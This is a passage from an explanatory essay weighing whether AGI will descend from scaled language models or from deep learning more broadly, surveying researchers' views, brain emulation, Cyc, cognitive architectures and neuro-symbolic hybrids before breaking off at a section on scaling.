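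Better algorithms also make more methods affordable. If they kept cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, they would close even the 10²⁰-fold gap in Christiano's comparison with evolution in about 42 years, with no increase in spending. Nobody knows whether that rate could last so long, but a method that is far too expensive today may become affordable. This matters for Sutton's complaint that deep learning is "weak and inefficient", which is partly about cost.

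A separate question is whether known methods will reach AGI first, which depends on what other methods people discover. Language models might be capable of reaching AGI by 2040 at a reasonable price, but a new kind of learning algorithm discovered in 2032 could get there sooner. Showing that prosaic AGI is possible would therefore not settle Christiano's estimate, which was about people actually building it.

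The claim that a method will reach AGI first is also different from the claim that it is the best method. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that would "almost certainly be based on Richard's vision".

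## Two versions of the claim: language models scaled up, or deep learning in general

Many researchers, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, think language models will never become AGI but are confident that some other kind of neural network will. Critics' positions are easier to understand if we separate two versions of the hypothesis, one about scaled-up language models and the other about deep learning in general.

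*Language-model continuity* is the narrower claim that AGI will be a scaled and further trained descendant of today's large language models. *Deep-learning continuity* is the broader claim that AGI will be a deep learning system, though perhaps not a language model.

The narrow version implies the broad one, because today's language models are deep neural networks and remain so when they are enlarged or trained further. But the broad version could be true even if the narrow one is false, since a network might become an AGI by learning from video and trial and error, without any training on text.

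Suppose someone gives the narrow version a 40 percent chance and the broad version 75 percent. The difference, 35 percent, is the chance they give to AGI being some other kind of deep learning system. If they became certain that language models would never reach AGI, they should drop the 40 percent and rescale what is left, which gives deep learning 35 out of 60. Their confidence in deep learning would fall from 75 to about 58 percent, a much smaller drop than the fall from 40 percent to zero for language models.

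Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built without qualitatively new ideas, which neither version quite captures. AGI might be a deep learning system that still depends on such an idea. The broader version of the claim would then be true, but the AGI would not be prosaic.

### Amodei and Sutskever: is anything missing?

Amodei thinks nothing essential has to change. He told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that reinforcement learning is now scaling the way pre-training did. On maths contests, for example, each doubling of a model's training time adds about the same number of points to its score.

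He does find it puzzling that language models train on trillions of tokens, when no human encounters trillions of words. He guesses that this doesn't matter, because a model, unlike a baby's brain, starts from random weights, so pre-training has to do some of the work of both evolution and childhood. After pre-training, he says, models are very good at learning from contexts of up to a million tokens.

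Patel asked why, in that case, companies spend so much on practice environments that teach models to use particular programs, such as Slack. Amodei replied that the aim is to train on a broad range of material, as it was when OpenAI chose GPT-2's training text.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks something fundamental is missing. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers, and he didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

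Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, but more extreme.

He also argues that evolution can't fully explain why people learn so well. It may explain why they learn to see and move so easily, since their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years, but it can't explain much about mathematics or programming, which are too recent. If people learn even those quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better learning method. He says he has opinions about the principle behind it but can't discuss them.

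Sutskever still expects the answer to be a form of deep learning. When Patel mentioned a reason one component might be too hard for a network to learn, Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning". He imagines a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows rather little but can learn any job. Such a system might or might not descend from a language model.

By July 2026 he was ready to scale again. When Nvidia agreed to give SSI about ten times as much compute, he said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Outsiders can't judge the research because the company has published none of it. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) found that SSI had released no model, product or paper by 25 November.

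### LeCun: predicting without the details

LeCun left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which builds *world models*. A world model predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. He agrees with language model developers that a network can learn a great deal by prediction, but disagrees about what it should predict.

A language model can give a probability to each token it might choose, because there are only perhaps 100,000 of them, but it can't do the same for every possible video frame. Even a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has about 10⁶¹⁶ possible versions. Most of the detail in a real frame is also unpredictable. If a camera pans across a garden, nobody could work out from the earlier frames where each leaf will be.

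In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun compares his solution to the way scientists work. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is meant to learn for itself what to ignore. One network, the encoder, turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation. Another, the predictor, takes the representation of what the system has seen and predicts the representation of what it hasn't. The two kinds of training differ in what they count as an error:

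text prediction: error = −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

JEPA: error = distance between the predicted representation and the actual one

In the garden, a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) could learn to represent "a tree in the wind" without the leaves, with no penalty for getting them wrong.

Unlike a text predictor, whose target is the next token in the text, a JEPA produces its own target. If the encoder gave the same numbers for every input, the prediction error would be zero, although the system would have learned nothing. LeCun calls this *collapse*. To prevent it, training also has to push the encoder to keep as much information about the input as it can.

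The other difference is in how the system acts. Given a goal, a system with a world model can predict the results of different sequences of actions and search for one that reaches the goal. To plan a month's work, it would use a higher level of the model that predicts further ahead in less detail. LeCun says a "pure" language model does no such search, since it produces one token after another. He accepts that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive kind of search and no longer counts them as pure language models. Language-model continuity allows for further training and added search, so the limits of a pure language model don't refute it.

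In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun dismissed the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports his claim that a four-year-old's visual cortex has received about as much data as the largest language models train on, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The comparison shows that video is plentiful, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one frame of a video is usually almost the same as the next.

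The evidence for JEPA is still modest. LeCun says AMI Labs' models can pick out physically impossible events in a video, which is far short of being able to run a factory. In September 2026 a vice-president of the company said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

Meanwhile, a rival, World Labs, has pursued the approach LeCun rejects. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduces a world model, a transformer that generates images, video and 3D scenes in full detail. World Labs reports that the model improves with more training compute. LeCun objects that video generators make up plausible details where they can't predict the real ones. That hardly matters for a film but may matter a lot for a robot, and Atlas doesn't yet show whether a generative model can plan well in the physical world.

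LeCun rejects the idea that scaling up language models will lead to AGI, but he still expects AGI to use deep learning, since JEPA, the architecture he proposes, is built from deep networks. It is less clear whether this AGI would be prosaic, because he says the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and JEPA may not be the last of them.

### Sutton and Marcus

In a language model's pre-training, the right answer is whatever a person wrote next, and the model's guess has no effect on what comes after it. Sutton wants an agent that pursues a goal, acts and learns from what happens. The standard way to do this is temporal-difference learning, which he helped to develop in the 1980s. The agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward it can expect from its present situation, called a value function, and corrects the estimate after every step:

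surprise = reward received + value of the new situation − value of the old one

The full version usually discounts later rewards slightly. Say a delivery robot expects 10 points from where it stands. It turns down a corridor, earns nothing on the way and finds a locked door, so it now expects only 6. The surprise is −4. The robot lowers its estimate for the place where it turned and becomes less likely to turn there again. It can do this without being told the right answer or waiting to see whether the parcel arrives.

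Companies already train language models with RL, but Sutskever points out that the simple form grades only the finished solution, so a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it learns anything from them. A value function would let it learn as soon as it noticed an approach was hopeless. Sutton's agent would also keep learning while in use.

Speaking to Amodei, Patel paraphrased Sutton's objection that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and special environments to learn to use Excel. Sutton clearly rejects the claim that scaled-up language models could reach general AI. His view of the broader claim about deep learning is less clear, because he wants fundamentally new ideas in deep learning, and how far a network trained by new rules would still count as deep learning depends on the rules.

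The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants AI to combine deep learning with other methods. Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) describes him as expecting the first AGIs to be built this way. The other methods he has in mind are mainly symbolic, meaning that a program applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. A rule such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent" works for any names, including ones the program has never seen, while a network has to learn the pattern from examples and may apply it unreliably.

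How much this departs from current practice depends on how the work is divided between the network and the symbolic rules. A language model that writes and runs a program to check a sum is already using a symbolic tool. Both versions of the claim would still hold if the AGI of 2035 were a network that called on such tools, but both would be false if the rules did most of the reasoning and the network only supplied their inputs.

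### Byrnes's argument from the cortex

Steven Byrnes expects the largest change. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has discovered yet.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks that the whole cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, that it starts out random, and that it accounts for most of human intelligence. For readers who doubt this, he makes a similar argument about the whole brain. Its design has to fit in the genome, which has about 3 billion letters and could be stored in 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's connections one by one. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection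 to life on the African savannah. He concludes that a fairly compact algorithm is enough for general intelligence if it has the right experience.

Nobody knows how that algorithm works. Dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict each other. Byrnes points out that if one of them were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that sees, talks and founds companies. Existing simulations are far more limited.

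This is a good argument that there is another route to AGI. It doesn't show that language models will fail, though Byrnes believes they will and chooses not to defend that view in the essay. The small genome isn't evidence against them, since the code that trains a language model is also tiny compared with the finished model. Gwern used the similarity between human and other primate brains to argue the opposite, that scale makes most of the difference.

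The argument also depends on how much evolution built into the brain. Amodei explains the data puzzle by saying that the brain isn't a blank slate. If he is right, the learning algorithm is only part of what makes people intelligent. Sutskever's point about mathematics and programming favours Byrnes's view.

Byrnes also replies to the objection that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. He associates this argument with Christiano and concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when there is a lot of money to be made, but he says they do happen and cites wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. A problem can be hard, he says, even if its solution turns out to be short and elegant.

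An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived in November 2026, which fits Byrnes's claim that an answer can go undiscovered for a very long time. Another objection to his view is that AI agents based on language models will discover the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes replies that he expects these agents to be useful in the way that Google and programming libraries are, but the proof makes this harder to believe than when he wrote it. He adds that he isn't sure he would care if they did discover it, because he worries about what happens after the discovery.

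Another objection is that the new paradigm would be just another kind of machine learning. Byrnes agrees that it would be machine learning, but he thinks the difference would matter. He guesses that it could train a human-level AGI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that language models needed in 2022. If so, controls on giant data centres would do little to stop it. He bases this guess on his opinions about what the brain computes, but Sutskever raises the possibility that neurons do more computation than people think. Byrnes puts AGI "probably 5–25 years" away, without much confidence.

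His AGI would refute the language-model version of the claim. It would confirm the deep-learning version only if the cortex's algorithm turned out to be something like gradient descent in a many-layered network.

### Alexander's family tree

Alexander argues that AGI may not be far away even if it needs a new paradigm, contrary to what some critics of language models conclude. He arranges AI methods in a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He then asks which of these will be the latest ancestor that AGI shares with today's chatbots, since a more recent one would leave less to invent.

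| Researcher | Most recent shared ancestor | Language-model continuity | Deep-learning continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Reasoning models (2024) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Sutskever | At least modern deep learning (2010) | Unclear | Accepts |
| LeCun | Modern deep learning (2010) | Rejects | Accepts |
| Sutton | Depends on his new learning rules | Rejects | Unclear |
| Marcus | Modern deep learning, for part of the system | Rejects | Accepts only as one ingredient |
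| Byrnes | Perhaps only neural networks (1950s) | Rejects | Depends on how the cortex learns |

Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, because that seems a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. The first argument is stronger. Byrnes, for example, would agree that the brain is a neural network but deny that anyone knows how it learns.

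To estimate how long a new branch would take, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. His numbers follow if we are looking at the current paradigm at a random moment in its life. Say it has lasted *T* years so far and will last *L* years in total. The fraction *T*/*L* is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. We will wait more than *t* further years if *L* is greater than *T* + *t*, which is the same as saying that *T*/*L* is less than *T*/(*T* + *t*). Since every fraction is equally likely,

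chance of waiting longer than *t* years = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. With *T* = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine years for the next advance of that size is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance that the advance comes sooner. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, which gives a median wait of 16 years for an advance of its size and a 25 percent chance of one within about five.

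Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should see a 25 percent chance of getting one in the next three to five years. That is about when believers in language models expect AGI. He calls the rule behind this estimate a useful upper bound, but it also gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for something as big as the transformer, and a 10 percent chance of waiting more than 81.

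The rule predicts badly just after a breakthrough and just before one. In 1968, a year after the first networks with several layers, it would have given a 2 percent chance of waiting more than 40 years for the next paradigm, and the wait was 42 years. Modern deep learning arrived in 2010, but someone using the rule in 2009 would have put the chance of a new paradigm within a year at 2 percent. The rule should do better on average, but half a dozen breakthroughs are too few to check.

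It also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. If reasoning models were a new paradigm, *T* is 2, and so is the median wait. As Genewein and colleagues noted, gains in efficiency have come largely from many small changes, so any short list of landmarks is partly subjective.

A bigger problem is that the rule predicts the arrival of any new paradigm, while the critics think a particular kind is needed. The next advance as important as the transformer might make models far cheaper but still leave them unable to learn on the job. If only half of such advances would supply what is missing, the 25 percent chance falls to about 12 percent. LeCun thinks AGI needs several breakthroughs. If it needed three, each with an independent 25 percent chance of arriving within three years, the chance of all three arriving by then would be under 2 percent.

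Alexander has reasons to expect faster progress than the rule suggests. The number of AI researchers has grown enormously, and AI is beginning to help them. But most of these researchers may not be looking for a new paradigm. Sutskever complains that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and that there are now more companies than ideas. Alexander has a stronger case that a new method could spread quickly once someone found it. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the data centres for that now exist. Sutskever adds that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, so testing an idea can take little compute.

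Alexander also argues that companies will ignore new paradigms as long as language models keep improving, then try existing alternatives and carry on from where they left off. This assumes that one of those alternatives is good enough. If Byrnes is right that nobody understands the algorithm that matters, that algorithm may not be among them.

His argument shows that "AGI needs a new paradigm" is a poor reason to stop worrying about AGI, but it gives much weaker support for any particular arrival date. A new paradigm might also come after AGI rather than being needed to reach it. Genewein and colleagues list paradigm shifts as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence.

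### An AGI that learned from video

Imagine that in 2034 a company trains a large network mainly on video, together with records of what robots and computer users did and what happened next. Text makes up a small share of the data. The network keeps updating its weights while it works, so it gets better at a job with practice. It soon does most cognitive work as well as people can.

Some of this has already begun on a small scale. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model, co-developed by LeCun, that adjusts during planning when its predictions are wrong, for example because an object is lighter than expected.

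The AGI of 2034 would confirm deep-learning continuity and refute language-model continuity. LeCun would have been right about the data, and Sutton about learning on the job. Amodei would have been wrong if he had predicted that language models would lead to AGI, but his Big Blob hypothesis could still be right, because it wasn't specifically about text. Whether the AGI would also be prosaic depends on how new its method of updating itself was.

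The answer would be less clear if the company had started from the weights of an old language model to save money. It would then have built the network by training a language model further, even if most of the network's knowledge came from video.

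## Brain emulation and hand-designed AI as alternative routes

In the early 2010s, many people who thought seriously about AGI expected it to come from something other than a large trained network. Some hoped to copy a human brain into a computer, and others to design a mind by hand, with people writing or structuring its knowledge, reasoning or goals. Both routes have since declined. For each, that could mean that someone showed it can't work, that a rival method overtook it, or that forecasters stopped giving it weight.

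### What forecasters expected in 2012–2014

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described five routes to an intellect far beyond ours: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thought emulation was unlikely within about 15 years because several technologies it needed didn't exist yet. He found AI harder to predict, and thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would have the right insight and write the seed of a superintelligence on an ordinary computer. Two years later, Christiano described almost the opposite route, in which developers scale up and adjust methods they already have.

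Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of about 550 people replied. One question was which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
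|---|---|
| The study of human thinking (cognitive science) | 48% |
| Cognitive architectures that join many parts | 42% |
| Algorithms borrowed from neuroscience | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| Methods that nobody knew about yet | 33% |
| Brain emulation | 29% |
| Systems based on logic | 21% |

Between 35 and 40 percent of the experts picked each of the main ingredients of today's language models: neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. More of them picked the study of the mind. Almost a third also picked methods that were still unknown, which wouldn't be needed if the prosaic AGI hypothesis is right.

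These numbers are a rough guide at best. Respondents could choose more than one option, and Müller and Bostrom wrote that the particular options weren't of much significance. They included the question partly to make respondents think about what building such a machine would require before giving a date.

Support for emulation, at 29 percent overall, also varied by group. None of the 29 highly cited AI researchers who replied chose it, but 46 percent of the 72 respondents from two AGI conferences in Oxford did, accounting for about two-thirds of its votes. Mainstream AI researchers never had much faith in this route, so the people who later lost interest in it were mostly a small community of forecasters and AGI enthusiasts.

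### Copying a brain without understanding it

Byrnes wants to find the algorithm that the cortex uses to learn, but whole brain emulation would not require knowing it. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes how engineers would scan a particular brain in great detail and build software that behaves in essentially the same way. The engineers would have to know what each small part does and how the parts connect, but not why the arrangement produces thought.

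Much of brain emulation's appeal was that it might not require understanding how the brain produces thought. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, half of the respondents to one question thought that understanding the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought would take at least a century or never happen. Emulation also had measurable milestones, whereas nobody had a clear way to tell how far AI was from success. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that extrapolating current technology might be enough to reach emulation.

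An emulation has to reproduce the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either contain the memory or report that it had none.

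The 2008 roadmap divides the work into three stages:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought the images would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres.
2. **Reconstruction.** Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons connect, and estimates properties such as the strength of each connection.
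3. **Simulation.** A computer updates the state of every part thousands of times a second, while a simulated body and environment supply sensations and respond to movements.

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail matters. Engineers can predict what a computer program will do without modelling the electric currents in the chip, because the currents affect the result only by making each bit a 0 or a 1. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain has a similar cut-off, below which a simple rule can replace the fine detail. They accepted that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such cut-off.

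"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" gives widely varying estimates of when computers could run one human brain in real time. The earlier dates assume that computing gets cheaper as fast as it had for supercomputers, and the later ones use the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | FLOP per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the state of its connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
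| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each small compartment of a neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of many chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Single molecules | The position and motion of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

The second figure comes from multiplying 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,000 operations per compartment at each step and 10,000 steps a second. Most people at the workshop thought one of the first three levels would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiology was sufficient.

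One participant was the economist Robin Hanson, whose 2016 book *The Age of Em* is the most detailed forecast based on this route. Hanson assumed that emulations, or "ems", would arrive within about a century and before any other human-level AI. Because software is cheap to copy, employers would copy the few hundred most productive people in huge numbers. Wages would fall to roughly the cost of running an em, and the economy would double every month or so.

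The forecast depended on slow progress in other kinds of AI. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human level. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years, which left plenty of time for emulation to be developed first. He mistakenly assumed that the rate would stay much the same. The book may still be a good account of what an em economy would be like if one ever exists.

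### Where emulation stands in 2026

In 1986, researchers published the first map of a whole nervous system, that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) presents what is now the largest complete map by number of neurons, covering a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

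For mice, researchers have mapped only a cubic millimetre, mostly of visual cortex. Princeton University (2025) reports that it contains more than half a billion connections, over four times as many as the whole fly brain. The team also recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched video clips, so they have data on both structure and function from the same tissue. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger, and according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*, the programme to map its connections is expected to take many years. The largest mapped human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or roughly a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

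Mapping brains is getting much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks new methods could map a mouse's 70 million neurons in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. Scientists would swell the tissue to make it easier to photograph, label neurons in different colours and use AI to trace them. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust had estimated that paying people to check the map of a mouse brain would alone cost at least $7 billion.

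A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds or how its connections change with experience. Scientists need recordings from living brains to learn this, and no one has recorded more than about half of a worm's neurons at once. Simulating the worm's few hundred neurons takes very little computing power, but researchers don't have the data to set the model's parameters, so a convincing digital worm still doesn't exist 40 years after the worm's wiring was mapped.

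The same problem affects simulations at human scale. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs (chips used for AI), 120 times slower than real time. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, because MRI is far too coarse to show individual neurons. The project showed that a computer can handle a network of that size, but it did not copy anyone's brain.

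Learning may be even harder to copy than wiring. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that most existing models hold the strength of their connections constant. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form a lasting memory. To work out the rules for how synapses change, scientists would have to follow the same ones over hours or days, but the imaging methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue.

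In March 2026 the company Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and released a video of a digital fly controlled by a model of a fly's brain. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a digital fly body, which also walked after training with deep reinforcement learning. Eon had also used reinforcement learning to connect its brain model to the body, so the fly's walking was poor evidence that the company had copied a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly", according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Even Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

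Earlier promises had damaged the field's reputation. Henry Markram, who started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union then put about €1 billion into the related Human Brain Project. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 website says Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

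None of this shows that emulation is impossible. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls it a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades away. Schons gives a similar estimate, but neither claims that emulation will arrive before other kinds of AGI. Schons first hoped that emulation would make AI safer, but AI has moved so fast that he is now less sure. He puts more emphasis on its value to science, since researchers could run some experiments on a digital brain before trying them on a living one.

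Deep learning has therefore overtaken emulation, and most forecasters no longer consider emulation a likely first route to AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that this could happen. Emulation is a much smaller field, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working on it directly. The 2026 memo accepts that spending on the scale of AI investment could bring emulation forward, but its author doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before AGI. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, the author thinks a human emulation would take at least a year or so, because the chemistry and slicing take time no matter how intelligent the planner is.

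The first emulations would also cost far more than the cheap workers Hanson describes. The memo estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. The estimate is rough, and Claude wrote most of the appendix behind it. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, an emulation would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour.

### Cyc: writing down common sense

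The best-known attempt to build general intelligence by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. He thought programs behaved stupidly because they lacked the millions of ordinary facts that people never bother to state, such as that a dead person doesn't buy things. He planned to write this knowledge as statements of logic and have a computer combine them to reach conclusions (Wolfram, 2023, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*).

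General rules save a great deal of writing. Suppose Cyc has the names of 10,000 groups of animals. Stating separately that no heron is a newt, no newt is a bat and so on would take up to 50 million statements. A single rule can replace them all: two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. But finding the right rules is hard when an argument takes hundreds of steps and there are millions of statements to choose from.

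According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), an essay by Yuxi Liu, Lenat predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge, Cyc would start learning the rest by reading and by running its own experiments. Liu calculates that the project reached about 30 million assertions after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, but the predicted shift to independent learning never happened.

The rate at which Cyc gained rules also suggests that it never began to teach itself. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that 100 person-years of work had produced about a million handwritten axioms, or 10,000 per person-year. The later totals work out at about 15,000 per person-year. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but self-teaching should have made the second rate far higher. A larger budget would have produced more rules, but there is little sign that it would have given Cyc the ability to learn.

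Cyc had practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was supposed to list suitable patients and the reasoning behind each match. That is a useful database, but Liu, in *Cyc*, found no evidence of general intelligence. He partly blames the company's secrecy, which also makes it hard for outsiders to know for certain what Cyc could do.

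Cyc did not meet its original goals, and language models then overtook it by learning from the kind of text that Cyc was supposed to read one day. This doesn't prove that logical systems can't be intelligent. Shortly before Lenat's death in 2023, he and Gary Marcus argued that language models and Cyc could make up for each other's weaknesses. A language model could translate ordinary sentences into logic, and Cyc could check the model's claims and show its reasoning.

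### Cognitive architectures and explicit theories

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind, with separate parts for functions such as memory, planning and learning. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, this approach had slightly more support than neural networks, and its support didn't differ significantly between the groups of respondents.

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is one of the oldest cognitive architectures. It chooses actions by applying if–then rules. If two rules lead to different actions and no other rule decides between them, Soar treats the choice as a smaller problem to solve first. It then stores the answer as a new rule, so it can choose immediately the next time. In 1997, Soar programs competently flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise, but people had written thousands of rules about air combat for them.

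OpenCog, which Ben Goertzel and others launched in 2008, is a hand-designed system intended to reach general AI. Its central memory is a network of concepts in which each link has a strength and a degree of confidence. "Cats are pets", for instance, might have a strength of 0.8. One component draws uncertain conclusions from these links, another evolves small programs that fit patterns in data, and a third controls how much attention each concept gets. Goertzel hoped for "cognitive synergy", meaning that the components together would solve problems that one alone could not. Developers used OpenCog to control virtual animals, analyse genetic data and support robot demonstrations, but it never came close to general intelligence. Goertzel still defends the approach and has led a redesign called Hyperon, which can use neural networks as components.

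Deep learning has overtaken these architectures too, though some of their ideas are still in use. An AI agent that keeps notes in files, makes a plan and calls a calculator has separate parts for memory, planning and tools, much as Soar's designers might have wanted. But a trained network makes nearly all the agent's decisions, and developers can quickly replace the parts around it.

The most theoretical version of hand-designed AGI would start with a precise account of ideal reasoning and derive a program from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted this kind of theory mainly for alignment. One starting point was AIXI, an ideal agent that would need impossible amounts of computation. By 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues had built a scaled-down version that learned noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a reduced Pac-Man without being told the rules. This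 was a success for the theory, but neural networks soon achieved far more.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", proposed in 2003, was another. It would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are extremely hard to find for any interesting program. In 2025 researchers borrowed the idea for the Darwin Gödel Machine but dropped the proofs, which were central to the original design. Instead, a language model edits the code of a programming agent and keeps the versions that do well in tests. The agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent.

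Nobody has shown that theory-first AGI is impossible either. It has attracted few researchers, and most forecasters now give it little weight because it has produced good mathematics but no competitive systems. Its remaining defenders can fairly reply that a theory might remain incomplete for decades and then suddenly become useful.

### Pairing networks with symbolic tools

The most successful descendants of hand-designed AI combine hand-written rules with machine learning. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic engine that applies the rules of geometry. The engine works out everything that follows from a diagram. If that doesn't prove the theorem, the language model suggests an addition, such as the midpoint of a line, and the engine runs again. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the engine solved 14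 without the language model and 25 with it.

This is good evidence for hybrids in subjects with exact rules, where the symbolic engine can't make a false step and the neural network supplies guesses that are hard to write down as rules. It is weaker evidence that AGI needs a symbolic component, because general-purpose reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the geometry problem, by writing ordinary prose without a geometry engine.

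Defenders of hybrids can still argue that a proof written in prose may contain a subtle error, while a symbolic checker can verify every step. This is a strong reason to give a network symbolic tools, especially where mistakes are serious, but a weaker reason to expect a separate route to AGI, because much of what people do, such as running a company or comforting a friend, has no exact rules to check against. Cyc is the longest-running attempt to write rules for everyday subjects like these.

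## Does performance keep rising as models grow?

The usual argument that deep learning will reach AGI has four premises:

1. A network's error falls predictably as its size, data and compute grow.
2. Developers can keep increasing all three.
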